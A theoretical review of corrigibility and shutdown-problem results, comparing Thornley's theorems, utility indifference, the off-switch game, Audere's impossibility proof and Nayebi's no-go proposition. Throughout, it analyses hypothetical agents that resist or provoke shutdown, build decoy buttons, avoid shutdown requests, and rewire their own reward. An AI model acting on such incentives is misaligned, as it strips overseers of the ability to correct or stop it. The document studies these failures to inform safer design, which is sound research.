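Two agents that would each wait alone also wait together if the value of both acting is the sum of the separate values. A small departure from that sum can change this. For example, let σ = β = 1, so that an agent waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and let μ = 0.4. Suppose acting together adds a bonus of 0.15. If the first agent expects the second to act, the first agent's action contributes 0.55 on average, so it no longer waits.

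Agrawal and colleagues generalise the 2016 game, as they claim. They cite Wängberg and colleagues, Carey, and Garber and colleagues, and they credit Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) with two simpler multi-agent cases. They do not cite Milli and colleagues, Neth or *Agent Incentives*, but none of these addresses how agents' choices combine. The shared-payoff failure still depends on human error, as in the single-agent game. If the human knew the true values and always chose the best option open to her, waiting would be at least as good for each agent, whatever the other did.

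## Thornley's three theorems compared with the earlier results

A robot in the off-switch game lets a person decide whether to switch it off because the person may know something it doesn't. Thornley's 2024 theorems concern agents that lack this reason to defer, and give conditions under which such an agent will try to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Thornley calls the theorems "more general than others in the nascent literature on the shutdown problem". We can check this only by comparing their conditions, as well as their conclusions, with those of the earlier results.

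Thornley models an agent that has finished training, so the framework has no reward function. It describes the agent by its preferences over histories (full sequences of states and actions) and over lotteries, which assign the agent's own probabilities to histories. An agent lacks a preference between two lotteries if it is indifferent or if it has a preferential gap, a lack of preference that remains when one of the lotteries is slightly improved.

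### The First Theorem: from preferences to actions

In what Thornley calls a "shutdown-influencing state", the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. A press always shuts the agent down, so the agent can't disobey. The agent gives up nothing by trying to prevent or cause a press, and its choice changes only the chance of a press, not what happens after a press or without one.

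The theorem states that an agent which prefers the future without a press will reliably try to prevent one, and an agent which prefers the future with a press will reliably try to cause one. It has six conditions:

1. **Option Set Independence.** The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. **Backward Induction.** The agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step and judges its present actions by those predictions.
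3. **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** Two histories that differ only in whether the agent tried to influence the button are equally good to it.
4. **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** Moving probability between two prospects that the agent values equally makes no difference to it.
5. **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
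6. **Better Chances.** The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

Under the third and fourth conditions, the agent's action doesn't affect how good the future is after a press, or how good it is without one. The agent is then choosing between a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance of staying on. If it prefers staying on, Better Chances makes it prefer the 90% chance, and transitivity connects the comparisons. Better Chances contains most of the conclusion, so the theorem is interesting mainly because it uses few other assumptions. In particular, it doesn't require the agent to have a preference between every two options.

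Thornley then asks which condition a useful agent could violate. An agent that violated Backward Induction wouldn't think even one step ahead, and Better Chances seems necessary for sensible action under uncertainty. The natural candidate is the third condition, which developers could get the agent to violate by training it to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley has two objections to relying on this approach.

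One worry is that an agent's dislike of interfering with the shutdown button may be too narrow. An agent punished for blocking someone's path to the button might learn to avoid only that, and build a decoy button instead. Thornley credits this worry partly to Soares and colleagues, who had objected to penalties for deception on similar grounds.

The other objection is that the dislike may be too weak. In the example, preventing a press raises the agent's chance of staying on by 40 percentage points. If the agent maximises expected utility and staying on is worth 10 more than shutting down, preventing a press gains it 4, so a dislike worth 5 is enough to stop it. If the agent later finds an opportunity that makes staying on worth 1,000 more than shutting down, preventing a press gains it 400, and a dislike worth 5 is no longer enough.

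### The Second Theorem: few pairs escape

The First Theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between the two futures. The Second Theorem limits how often an agent can lack such a preference. Its conditions are Option Set Independence, transitivity and completeness (the agent has no preferential gaps). If an agent that meets these conditions lacks a preference between X and Y, then anything it prefers to X it also prefers to Y, and anything it likes less than X it also likes less than Y.

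The proof first uses completeness to infer indifference from the lack of preference between X and Y. It then uses transitivity to show that every preference the agent has between X and another option also holds for Y. Thornley takes the facts about transitivity that the proof needs from a lemma in Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*.

Thornley applies this to an agent trained to discover facts. It can have a short history, in which it shuts down early, or a long one, and in either case it discovers between 0 and 5 facts. This gives 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of a short history and a long one. To be useful, the agent should prefer more facts to fewer when the length is the same. If it is indifferent between 4 facts in a short history and 2 in a long one, it must then prefer 3 facts in a long history to 4 in a short one, and 4 in a short history to 1 in a long one. It can therefore be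 indifferent between each short history and at most one long history, so it lacks a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference that can lead to interference, by the First Theorem.

The count doesn't measure how often the agent will face each pair. An agent that cared only about the number of facts would be indifferent in exactly the 6 pairs with equal numbers, but those pairs will rarely come up if staying on usually yields more facts.

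The theorem therefore implies that an agent which lacks a preference in many more pairs must violate one of the conditions. In a comment on the essay *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, Thornley compared the Second Theorem to the essay's claim that the behaviour people want from such an agent implies incomplete preferences. In a follow-up, Thornley used a single, simpler theorem to propose training agents to have incomplete preferences.

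### The Third Theorem: what a patient agent will give up

Interfering with a button normally takes time and resources that the agent could have used to pursue its goal. The Third Theorem covers this case. It assumes Option Set Independence, completeness and transitivity. It also assumes that the agent cares only about when shutdown comes and how far it achieves its goal at each step, so we can write a history as a list of utilities.

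The last condition is patience. Let *i* be the utility at an earlier step and *j* the utility at a later one, and let *a*, *b* and *c* stand for whatever comes before, between and after them. An agent is patient in this case if

$$\langle a,\,i-e,\,b,\,j+ke,\,c\rangle\;\succ\;\langle a,\,i,\,b,\,j,\,c\rangle\;\succ\;\langle a,\,i+e,\,b,\,j-le,\,c\rangle$$

where ≻ means "is preferred to". The agent would give up *e* now to gain *ke* later, and would refuse an extra *e* now that lost it *le* later.

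Add a fourth history, ⟨*a*, *i*, *b*, shutdown⟩, in which shutdown replaces the later step. Because the agent's preferences are complete, it must rank this history below, above or equal to the middle one. If it ranks shutdown below or equal to the middle history, it prefers the left-hand history to shutdown, so it will accept *e* less now to stay on. If it ranks shutdown above or equal to the middle history, it prefers shutdown to the right-hand history, so it will pass up an extra *e* now to shut down. The more patient the agent, the larger *e* can be for the same later gain or loss.

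Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and is indifferent between shutting down immediately and running one more step without discovering anything. Then it would rather discover no facts at the first step and 101 at the second than discover 50 at the first and shut down. It would give up 50 facts, and whatever resources they required, to prevent the shutdown.

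Part of this sacrifice is ordinary investment. If the agent is indifferent between shutdown and the middle history, it would give up nothing just to get that history instead of shutdown, but it gives up *e* for a better future that it can have only by staying on. The theorem also compares histories that the agent is certain to get, which is why Thornley writes that it "suggests" a willingness to spend resources on the button.

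Thornley argues that we can't simply remove an agent's patience, since an agent that cared only about the next step would seem to us to be "flailing wildly". MONA, which Google DeepMind published the following year, partly addresses this by using an overseer's approval to supply the foresight. The trade-off in the theorem remains, but a person can supply some of the patience that the agent would otherwise need.

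### Wider agents, narrower situations

Thornley explains in a footnote that the three theorems are more general than those of Soares and colleagues because they apply to a wider class of agents and specify when an incentive to manipulate the button leads to action.

The claim about agents is correct for the First Theorem. Representing an agent as maximising expected utility requires assuming that it can compare any two lotteries and that no outcome outranks another absolutely. The First Theorem assumes neither. It covers, for example, an agent that ranks outcomes by how much harm they do and counts facts only to break ties, so no number of facts makes up for any harm. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues for utilities that allow such absolute rankings. *A pedagogical guide to corrigibility*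 describes the 2015 results as straightforward consequences of maximising expected utility, and the First Theorem reaches a similar conclusion from much weaker assumptions.

The class still generally excludes agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, which Neth discussed, because they violate the fourth condition. Thorstad describes this condition as a weakened independence axiom.

The point about action is a smaller advance. The 2015 agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, so it already acts on an incentive unless a third option is better still. The 2015 theorems compare a manipulative action with one default, whereas the First Theorem shows that the manipulative action beats both alternatives.

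The older theorems are more general in one respect, because they cover cases where manipulating the button lowers the value of the outcome, which the First Theorem excludes. In the earlier example, leaving the button alone was worth 10 if no press came, and blocking or provoking a press left only 9. The general result of Soares and colleagues implies that the agent blocks the button if shutdown is worth less than 7.75 and provokes a press if shutdown is worth more than 10.25. Between those values it leaves the button alone, because it would lose more than it gained by interfering. If interfering doesn't lower the value, both thresholds move to 10 and only an exactly indifferent agent leaves the button alone, as in the First Theorem.

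The Third Theorem reintroduces sacrifices but leaves out probabilities, so it doesn't contain the 2015 result either. In the 2015 example with shutdown worth 0, the agent would accept a loss of up to about 4.4 to block the button. That limit depends on how much the agent would lose by shutting down and how far blocking reduces the chance of a press. In the Third Theorem, the limit depends instead on how the agent trades earlier gains against later ones.

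### Which condition an indifferent agent violates

For utility indifference, Thornley cites Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, which extends the method from shutdown to any change in an agent's values. In one of its examples, an agent is unsure whether it ought to bake cakes or cause deaths, and can produce either one cake or three deaths. If it expects to hear that cakes are right, asking leads to a value of 1. Not asking lets it count three deaths at half weight, for 1.5, so it avoids the question. Armstrong removes this motive with a correction for switching from a utility function *u* to another, *v*:

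$$v-\mathbb{E}[v\mid u\to v]+\mathbb{E}[u\mid u\to u]$$

Here *u* → *v* means that the switch happens, and *u* → *u* means that it fails. If *v* rewards shutting down, this is the same correction that Soares and colleagues used for the button.

Thornley states that agents with such a correction violate Option Set Independence. Suppose an agent's only task is worth 10 if the shutdown button isn't pressed, so the correction makes shutdown worth 10 as well. If a second task worth 15 becomes available, the correction raises the value of shutdown to 15. The agent now prefers shutting down to doing the first task, although neither option has changed.

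The violation occurs only when the agent's later options change. Within one fixed problem, the correction for each first action depends only on that action, so adding another first action doesn't change how the agent ranks the others.

An indifferent agent avoids the Second Theorem by violating this condition. If the fact-finding agent meets the 36 pairs one at a time, the correction can make it indifferent in all of them, because the value of a given short history changes to match the long history it is paired with. An agent with fixed valuations can be indifferent in at most 6 of the pairs. The First Theorem then does not apply to the indifferent agent, since it has no preference for either future.

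An agent with this correction can still behave badly, as Thornley acknowledges by citing the failures listed in 2015. In one of them, a coin toss is worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so no press is worth 10 and the correction makes a press worth 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm. The First Theorem's setting excludes this case because the arm changes what the agent can expect if the button isn't pressed. An agent can pass Thornley's test in every shutdown-influencing state and still fail the test set by Soares and colleagues.

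Indifference can also make an agent less useful. Suppose an indifferent agent can discover 50 facts now or 101 later, and knows it will be shut down in between. One of Armstrong's lemmas implies that it plans as though the shutdown would never happen, so it waits for the 101 and discovers nothing. The patient agent in the Third Theorem would instead have tried to prevent the shutdown.

### Why the off-switch game falls outside the First Theorem

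In the earlier off-switch game example, a robot that bypasses the human takes the action whether it is worth +10 or −10. If the robot waits and she doesn't press the switch, the action must be worth +10, because she would have stopped a bad one. The robot's expected payoff without a press therefore depends on whether it waited, and the definition of a shutdown-influencing state rules out that dependence.

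The game also shows that the theorem's informal summary does not hold outside that setting. Once the robot has waited, it would prefer that she not press the switch, since not pressing is worth 10 and pressing is worth 0. But it still leaves the switch alone, because on average waiting is worth 6 and bypassing her is worth 2.

If a coin flip replaces the human, the robot learns nothing when the switch isn't pressed, and the First Theorem applies. The theorem then implies that the robot in this example will bypass the switch, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observed. It also extends their observation to agents that don't maximise expected utility, though Thornley doesn't draw the connection.

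Whether a button press is informative depends on the agent's goal. For an agent that only wants to discover facts, the human's decision may carry little information about how many it will find, so the First Theorem's setting is a fair approximation. The robot in the game also has complete and transitive preferences, so the Second Theorem applies to it. It prefers one option to the other in most pairs and still doesn't interfere. The inference from having preferences to interfering therefore depends on the First Theorem's setting.

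Benavoli and colleagues later combined the two approaches in a game where the human sends a shutdown instruction along with her preferences, and the robot can block or cause shutdown.

### Patience and the discount factor

Turner and colleagues had also found that patience matters, but they studied how many goals favour shutdown, while Thornley studies how much one agent will sacrifice. An agent with discount factor γ would give up at most 101γ facts now to gain 101 at the next step. The table compares this limit with the corridor example from the power-seeking theorems.

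| Discount factor γ | Permutations in which shutdown is optimal | Facts the agent would give up now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 50.5 |
| 0.9 | 25% | 90.9 |
| Approaching 1 | 25% | Approaching 101 |

Thornley's example needs only a discount factor above 50/101 (about 0.495), so it doesn't depend on extreme patience. Once the agent is patient enough to ignore the corridor, more patience no longer reduces the share of permutations, but it still increases the sacrifice.

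Patience also has different effects in the two results. In the corridor example, greater patience makes agents with some goals switch from preferring shutdown to preferring survival. In the Third Theorem, it makes an agent willing to give up more for whichever of the two it prefers, but the theorem doesn't imply that survival is the more common preference. An argument that patient agents will mostly resist shutdown rather than seek it still needs a claim about which goals they are likely to have.

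### Whom Thornley cites

In a footnote to the claim of greater generality, Thornley cites earlier papers on the problem, including those by Soares and colleagues, Armstrong (2015), Orseau and Armstrong, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Wängberg and colleagues, Carey, Turner and colleagues, and Carey and Everitt. Thornley therefore knew of all three lines of earlier theory.

The full reference list omits Armstrong's original 2010 report and Armstrong and O'Rourke's *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017). Neither omission affects the theorems, because the 2015 papers contain the correction term. The 2017 paper would have helped explain the violation of Option Set Independence, because it distinguishes making rewards depend on an event from "effective disbelief", where an agent behaves as if an event could never happen.

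Thornley also doesn't cite *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues. In a shutdown-influencing state, the agent's choice can affect its prospects only through the button, so an expected-utility maximiser that prefers one future to another has an instrumental control incentive on the button. The First Theorem adds whether the agent will try to cause or prevent the button press, and it also covers agents without a utility function. Citing the older concept would have clarified the difference between an incentive and an action without weakening the result.

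The absence of Turner and Tadepalli matters more. Their retargetability theorem applies even to a player that picks outcomes at random and has no preferences, a case that none of Thornley's theorems covers. Thornley's First Theorem predicts what a particular agent will do, and theirs does not. Neither is more general than the other, so the claim about the literature as a whole is too strong. By the standard set out earlier, Thornley overlooked this result. The same list omits Krakovna and Kramar, whose argument is about which goals training produces and doesn't compete with the theorems.

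### Has anyone asked the agent to shut down?

Thorstad objects that the First Theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to shut down. For example, a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk prefers eating it to leaving it, but may also prefer to drop it once its owner says so. Thorstad argues that the theorem captures only the unconditional kind of preference, and adds to the model an earlier step in which a human may request shutdown.

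A request to shut down could change the agent's choice because it is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and because it gives an agent that cares about people's wishes a reason to comply.

The evidence from a shutdown request changes the agent's beliefs, but the theorem still applies. Suppose carrying on is normally worth 10, shutting down is worth 0, and a catastrophe would be worth −100. If the request raises the agent's probability of catastrophe to 20%, carrying on is worth 8 − 20 = −12, so the agent prefers to shut down. Thorstad concludes that many agents would then seek shutdown, as the theorem predicts for an agent with that preference. Thornley would count it as a failure if the agent caused the shutdown button to be pressed, but Thorstad has dropped the requirement that it not do so. If the request raised the probability to only 5%, carrying on would be worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5,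 and the agent would try to prevent the button from being pressed.

Thorstad presents this as the lesson of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but in the off-switch game the robot gets the information after it has chosen to wait, so the theorem doesn't cover that game. A request that arrives before the choice only gives the agent new beliefs to act on.

The second effect does mean that the theorem doesn't apply to the agent. Thornley's histories include past events, so they can include a request. An agent that cares about honouring requests will rank a history in which it was asked to stop and complied above one in which it was asked and interfered. It therefore violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

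Thornley's doubts about training such a dislike then apply. Thorstad has a good answer to one of them, which is that developers need to train a specific aversion to each kind of interference only if the agent is otherwise unconcerned with what people want. A general concern for people's requests would rule out decoy buttons even if nobody had thought of them. This concern might still be too weak when the agent has a lot to gain, and Thorstad's argument that an agent can fall short of full alignment without risking a catastrophe doesn't show how strong it would be.

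The objection also leaves out how an agent behaves before it receives a request. An agent that obeys requests may still learn to avoid them, just as a dog that drops things when told may learn to eat them where its owner can't see. Thorstad's own version of the shutdown problem requires that agents not try to prevent requests, and that requirement has to be tested on an agent that has not yet received one. Such an agent has a reason to allow the request if it expects to learn something from it, but this is the off-switch game's argument and depends on that game's assumptions.

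Thorstad is therefore right that we can't use the theorem to show that agents would resist a clear warning of catastrophe unless we also make assumptions about their beliefs and concern for people. The theorem still holds, because each of the agents described either satisfies its conclusion or violates one of its conditions.

### Generalised or rederived?

Thornley takes the shutdown problem from Soares and colleagues, cites their theorems and says how his three differ. His theorems also reach different conclusions, so none of them is a rederivation.

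The First Theorem extends the 2015 finding to agents that don't maximise expected utility, but only where the agent sacrifices nothing by interfering. The Second Theorem applies a standard fact about complete and transitive preferences, which Thornley credits to Sen, to a question the earlier papers hadn't addressed. Soares and colleagues had shown that giving shutdown a fixed value goes wrong when an agent's prospects change. The Second Theorem explains why this problem is hard to avoid for any agent whose preferences are complete and don't depend on its options. The Third Theorem is new in linking an agent's patience to what it will sacrifice to influence the button, although the idea that an agent will make such a sacrifice dates from 2015.

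Thornley presents the theorems as a guide to which conditions a safe agent might violate, but later readers sometimes overlook those conditions. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on the governance of AI agents, restates the theorems and infers from the corrigibility results that "a stop cannot be assured from inside the agent". It recommends permissions and external controls that don't depend on the agent's cooperation. Those precautions may be sensible, but the theorems apply only to agents that meet their conditions.

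## Two further impossibility results and what they owe to indifference

Thornley's First Theorem applies to agents that prefer one future to the other. A designer might therefore try to build an agent that does its job well but doesn't care whether anyone presses the shutdown button. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* (Audere, 2023), a LessWrong post, proves that no agent with coherent preferences can satisfy one natural version of these requirements.

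### Four ways to send a courier

The proof concerns a utility function *U* and an event *X* that the agent should be indifferent to, such as a press of the button. The condition that Audere calls "sane pure bets" requires the agent to prefer action *A* to action *B* whenever

$$\Pr(X\mid A)=\Pr(X\mid B)\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}[U\mid A]>\mathbb{E}[U\mid B]$$

In other words, the agent should pursue *U* normally when its choice makes no difference to the chance of *X*. "Weak indifference" requires it to prefer *A* to *B* whenever

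$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid A,X]>\mathbb{E}[U\mid B,X]\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}[U\mid A,\neg X]>\mathbb{E}[U\mid B,\neg X]$$

An agent that violated this condition would accept a loss in both cases just to change how likely each case was.

In Audere's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and exactly one of them will win. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side, and it should profit from the bet without caring who wins. The courier is a peacemaker who will probably persuade the country he visits to surrender, so that country has only a 10% chance of winning. A winning bet pays 1, and the courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting.

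| Action | Courier goes to | Bet on | *U* if Northland wins | *U* if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| NS | Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| SS | Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| SN | Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The two conditions then fix four preferences:

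1. The agent must prefer NS to NN by sane pure bets, because the chances are the same and 0.8 is more than 0.1.
2. It must prefer SS to NS by weak indifference, because SS pays 0.1 more whoever wins.
3. It must prefer SN to SS by sane pure bets.
4. It must prefer NN to SN by weak indifference.

These preferences are circular, so none of the four actions is best. An agent with them would also pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the action it started with. Audere shows how to build a similar problem for any utility function that gives different values to at least two outcomes.

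A commenter on the post translated the story into a shutdown problem. Northland's victory stands for the agent staying on, and sending the courier to Northland stands for behaving in a way that looks dangerous, so that people will probably shut the agent down. A bet on Northland is a long project that pays off only if the agent keeps running, and a bet on Southland is work that people can interrupt without loss. An agent that is about to alarm its evaluators should choose the interruptible work, as sane pure bets requires.

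Audere also derives weak indifference from a simpler condition, that the agent should be indifferent between two actions if they give the same expected *U* when *X* happens and the same when it doesn't. Suppose *A* gives a higher expected *U* than *B* in both cases, and let *C* be an action with the payoffs of *A* and the probabilities of *B*. The agent prefers *C* to *B* by sane pure bets and is indifferent between *A* and *C* by the simpler condition, so it prefers *A* to *B*. Another commenter asked how to construct *C*. The derivation requires the agent to have preferences about such an action even if its environment doesn't make the action possible, an assumption the four-action proof doesn't need.

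### Dominance when actions change the odds

Weak indifference is a form of dominance reasoning, which tells an agent to choose whatever is better in every case. This is reliable if the choice doesn't affect which case arises. When two actions make *X* equally likely, the one that does better in both cases also has the higher expected utility, so the sane pure bets condition already requires the agent to prefer it. Weak indifference adds a requirement only when the actions give *X* different probabilities, and dominance reasoning is known to be unreliable there. For example, a student might reason that, whether they pass or fail, they would be happier not to have revised, but this ignores the effect of revision on their chance of passing.

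Designers want the agent not to care about *X*, so they intend it to ignore its effect on the probability of *X*. But the agent also has to weigh the two cases against each other when it bets. If it gives each country's victory a fixed weight of one half, NN and SS are worth 0.5 and the other actions 0.4. It satisfies weak indifference but bets on the country that its courier has persuaded to surrender. If it uses the real probabilities, it bets well but prefers NS to SS, which violates weak indifference.

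A third commenter suggested tossing a coin between NS and SN, which leaves each country with an even chance of winning. This mixture has an expected utility of 0.8 whichever country wins. No option averages more than 0.8, so neither condition ranks anything above the mixture, and the agent has an acceptable choice in this example. But the argument relies on an exact tie between NS and SN, and the preferences among the original four actions are still circular.

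One objection to indifference is that it may not be desirable, since shutdown can be evidence of low utility. The off-switch game starts from the same idea. Its robot maximises the human's expected utility using real probabilities, so it satisfies sane pure bets but not weak indifference.

### A bet against shutdown

Utility indifference does the opposite. The 2015 correction term makes a button press worth exactly as much as the agent would have expected without one, so only outcomes without a press affect the agent's first decision. Suppose the agent's normal goal is to have as many paperclips as possible a year from now. It can place a sealed bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if someone does. The bet stays sealed for 364 days, so it can't influence whether anyone presses the button.

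If the chance of a press is 99%, the bet loses about 990,000 paperclips on average, but the agent still takes it. It gains one paperclip if nobody presses the button, and the correction term then raises the value of a press by the same amount. Even if the shutdown utility counted the destroyed paperclips, the correction would cancel the loss. Audere points out that the agent will accept any odds when it bets that nobody will press the button.

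This failure was already implicit in the earlier papers. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent makes its first decision as if it believed the button wouldn't be pressed, so it will bet accordingly. They also mentioned that Armstrong's version of the method leads agents to take bad gambles. Armstrong had already proved in the 2010 report that the agent's decisions before the trigger event don't depend on the event's probability. Armstrong meant this as a virtue, but it also means the agent can't bet sensibly on the event.

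Audere's bet differs from the 2015 case in which an agent builds an arm to press its own button when a coin lands tails. That agent gains by controlling when the button is pressed, whereas the agent in Audere's bet accepts terrible odds on a press it can't affect.

The 2015 theorem concerns one utility function, which left open whether a better correction term might keep the indifference and remove the bad bets. Audere proves that this is impossible for every agent that satisfies weak indifference and has no circular preferences, and presents the 2015 proposal as one example. The proof generalises the 2015 theorem in the sense defined earlier, although Audere works out the paperclip bet afresh without mentioning the theorem that implies it.

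The proof assumes sane pure bets, which is only one reading of the fifth of the 2015 conditions, that the agent should otherwise maximise its normal utility. The proof therefore doesn't show that the five conditions are inconsistent, and Audere doesn't say that it does. On another reading, the normal utility matters only if nobody presses the button, so an agent that disregards its losses after a press is doing what the designers asked. A commenter defended this reading, not wanting an agent with a shutdown button "to be making contingency plans" for the time after a press. Audere replied that such an agent would still bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody would press the button.

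Both points seem right. Indifference to what happens after shutdown removes some of the agent's reasons to interfere with shutdown, but it also lets anyone who offers the right bet drain the agent's resources. Audere recommends looking for agents that violate one of the conditions in limited ways, with a known bound on the damage. A cap on how much the agent may bet on its own survival would be one such limit.

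### The causal repair

The commenter who translated the courier story also objected to sane pure bets. Suppose an AI system is trying to raise human intelligence. It can run careful studies with people's agreement, or release a virus that raises intelligence faster and also makes people love the system and never want to turn it off. The chance of a press is close to zero either way, and sane pure bets depends on that chance but not on how it became so low, so it favours the virus.

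This is a good reason to reject the condition as a general rule, but it doesn't weaken the proof. In both steps that use sane pure bets, the courier goes to the same country and only the letter differs. A narrower condition that covered only choices with no influence on *X* would produce the same circle.

The commenter's proposed repair was Taylor's causal indifference with adjustable weights on the two cases. The weights reflect how worried the designers are about having to shut the agent down. The comment doesn't mention causal indifference, so the commenter rederived the rule. But the comment points to another of Taylor's proposals, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which formalises an idea of Chris Olah's.

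The causal rule fixes a fault in an older rule that used fixed weights with ordinary conditional probabilities. The article on utility indifference at Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, illustrates the fault with an asteroid that has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. An agent using the older rule can commit to pressing its button if and only if the asteroid hits. Given that the button isn't pressed, the asteroid must have missed, so the commitment looks like an excellent way to protect the Earth. Under the causal rule, the agent considers what would happen if something set the button independently of the asteroid, and the commitment achieves nothing.

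The article also mentions a suspected drawback. An agent that cuts the link between the button and its causes may assign very low probability to the world it is actually in. For example, if people press the button because they have seen smoke, the agent's calculation leaves out that a press is evidence of a fire.

The causal rule doesn't fix the betting problem either. If the shutdown utility ignores paperclips, the agent still accepts the million-paperclip bet. If it counts them and both weights are one half, the agent rejects that bet but accepts another that wins 1 if the button isn't pressed and loses 0.9 if it is. The agent accepts this bet even when a press is 99% likely and the average loss is 0.88. The causal rule stops the agent from arranging presses to suit itself, but the agent's weights still aren't the real probabilities.

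### Nayebi's no-go proposition

Audere's result rules out a pair of conditions. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes a broader claim, that no agent maximising the discounted sum of a single reward can meet all five of the 2015 conditions in every environment of a certain kind. The setting is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent has to infer the state from incomplete observations. Nayebi adds three ingredients:

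1. A shutdown action leads to a state that the agent can never leave, where the reward is 0 forever.
2. A rewiring action permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant *r̄*, which is more than twice any reward the agent could otherwise get.
3. Some states are catastrophic for people but still give the agent a positive reward.

The proof, in the paper's appendix, has one step for each ingredient. Let the highest ordinary reward be 1 per step, *r̄* = 3, and the discount factor γ = 0.9.

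1. Shutting down is worth 0, so the agent won't do it whenever carrying on is worth more than 0.
2. Rewiring is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, while the best an agent can do without rewiring is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. It therefore rewires whenever it can.
3. Suppose each catastrophic state leads to a hidden resource that pays *r̄*/2 = 1.5 per step. This is more than any ordinary reward, so the agent heads for the resource and passes through the catastrophe on the way.

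Nayebi concludes that the agent violates the condition against preventing a press and the condition that it should otherwise pursue its normal goal.

Only the rewiring step contributes much to the result. In the shutdown step, the agent shuts down unprompted, with no button or person involved. An agent that stays on when no one has asked it to shut down is behaving as Soares and colleagues wanted. If the state recorded whether someone had pressed a button, a reward of −1 for every step after a press would make shutting down the best choice.

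The catastrophe step conflicts with the proposition's assumption that the constant *r̄* is more than twice every other reward, because the new resource gives a reward of exactly half of *r̄*. A smaller reward of 1.2 per step would satisfy the assumption, but an agent that could get 3 per step by rewiring itself would have no reason to pursue it.

The remaining step, rewiring, does show that the agent abandons its normal goal. Whether the agent also resists shutdown depends on whether the rewired reward continues after shutdown, which Nayebi leaves unclear. The agent loses nothing by being off if the reward continues, but loses 3 per step if it stops.

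### Shutdown resistance or reward tampering?

Nayebi writes that the proposition "generalizes the shutdown-resistance results" of 2015, but its premises don't cover the 2015 theorems. Those theorems concern an agent that can make a press of the shutdown button more or less likely. Nayebi's model adds partial observation and an endless future, but it includes no probability of a press that the agent could influence. It also fixes the value of shutdown at 0 and doesn't cover an agent that wants to be shut down.

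The two agents treat their own goals in opposite ways. The 2015 agent evaluates outcomes with a utility function that its actions cannot alter, and Soares and colleagues argue that such an agent will usually protect its goal from modification. Nayebi's agent maximises whatever reward it will receive, so it has an incentive to overwrite the source of that reward.

Nayebi says the proposition also generalises Orseau and Armstrong's discussion of safe interruptibility. The appendix extends the argument to the general environments they considered, but it doesn't cover their results, which show that some reward-maximising learners can ignore interruptions.

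The rewiring step belongs to an older line of work on reward tampering. Taylor and Olah's proposal uses the example of an AI system that could rewrite the program that computes its reward. Under the proposal, the system maximises reward but ignores any effect that runs through the program's source code, so it gains nothing by rewriting it. This also gets around Nayebi's proposition, because an agent that calculated the value of rewiring as though its reward program stayed the same would not count the gain of 3 per step. Nayebi cites a 2021 paper on reward tampering by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, but only for its treatment of shutdown incentives. The core of the proposition is therefore closer to rederiving the tampering incentive than to generalising the shutdown results.

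### Is the remedy a single reward?

Nayebi's solution is to give the agent five utilities instead of one:

- *U*<sub>1</sub> is +1 if the assistant waits for the human's decision and −1 if it acts without asking or turns itself off.
- *U*<sub>2</sub> subtracts up to 1 for changing the chance that the off switch works.
- *U*<sub>3</sub> is +1 if all the assistant's messages are true and −1 otherwise.
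- *U*<sub>4</sub> subtracts up to 1 for side effects.
- *U*<sub>5</sub> is the usefulness of the task, between −*B* and *B*.

The assistant maximises the weighted sum

$$U_A=\alpha_1U_1+\alpha_2U_2+\alpha_3U_3+\alpha_4U_4+\alpha_5U_5$$

with the weights in descending order and far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for acting without permission, lying or causing side effects. If *B* = 1 and the side-effect penalty is always 0 or 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet Nayebi's requirements. An assistant that acts without asking gets at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. One that waits never disables the switch, so even if everything else goes wrong it gets 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. It therefore always waits.

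But a weighted sum of five utilities is a single number, and in a game with many rounds the assistant maximises the discounted sum of that number, which is the kind of objective the proposition rules out. In the workshop version, published in February 2026, Nayebi acknowledges that the utilities are combined linearly but argues that the gaps between the weights avoid the no-go result.

The gaps can't do that, because they determine how the five terms compare with one another, and the rewiring action replaces their total. With the weights above, the assistant can score at most 7 + 4 + 1 = 12 per step. If rewiring gave 25 per step, its discounted total would be 250 at γ = 0.9, against at most 120 for good behaviour. The workshop version adds a side-effect penalty for changing the assistant's values, but rewiring replaces this bounded term along with the rest of the sum.

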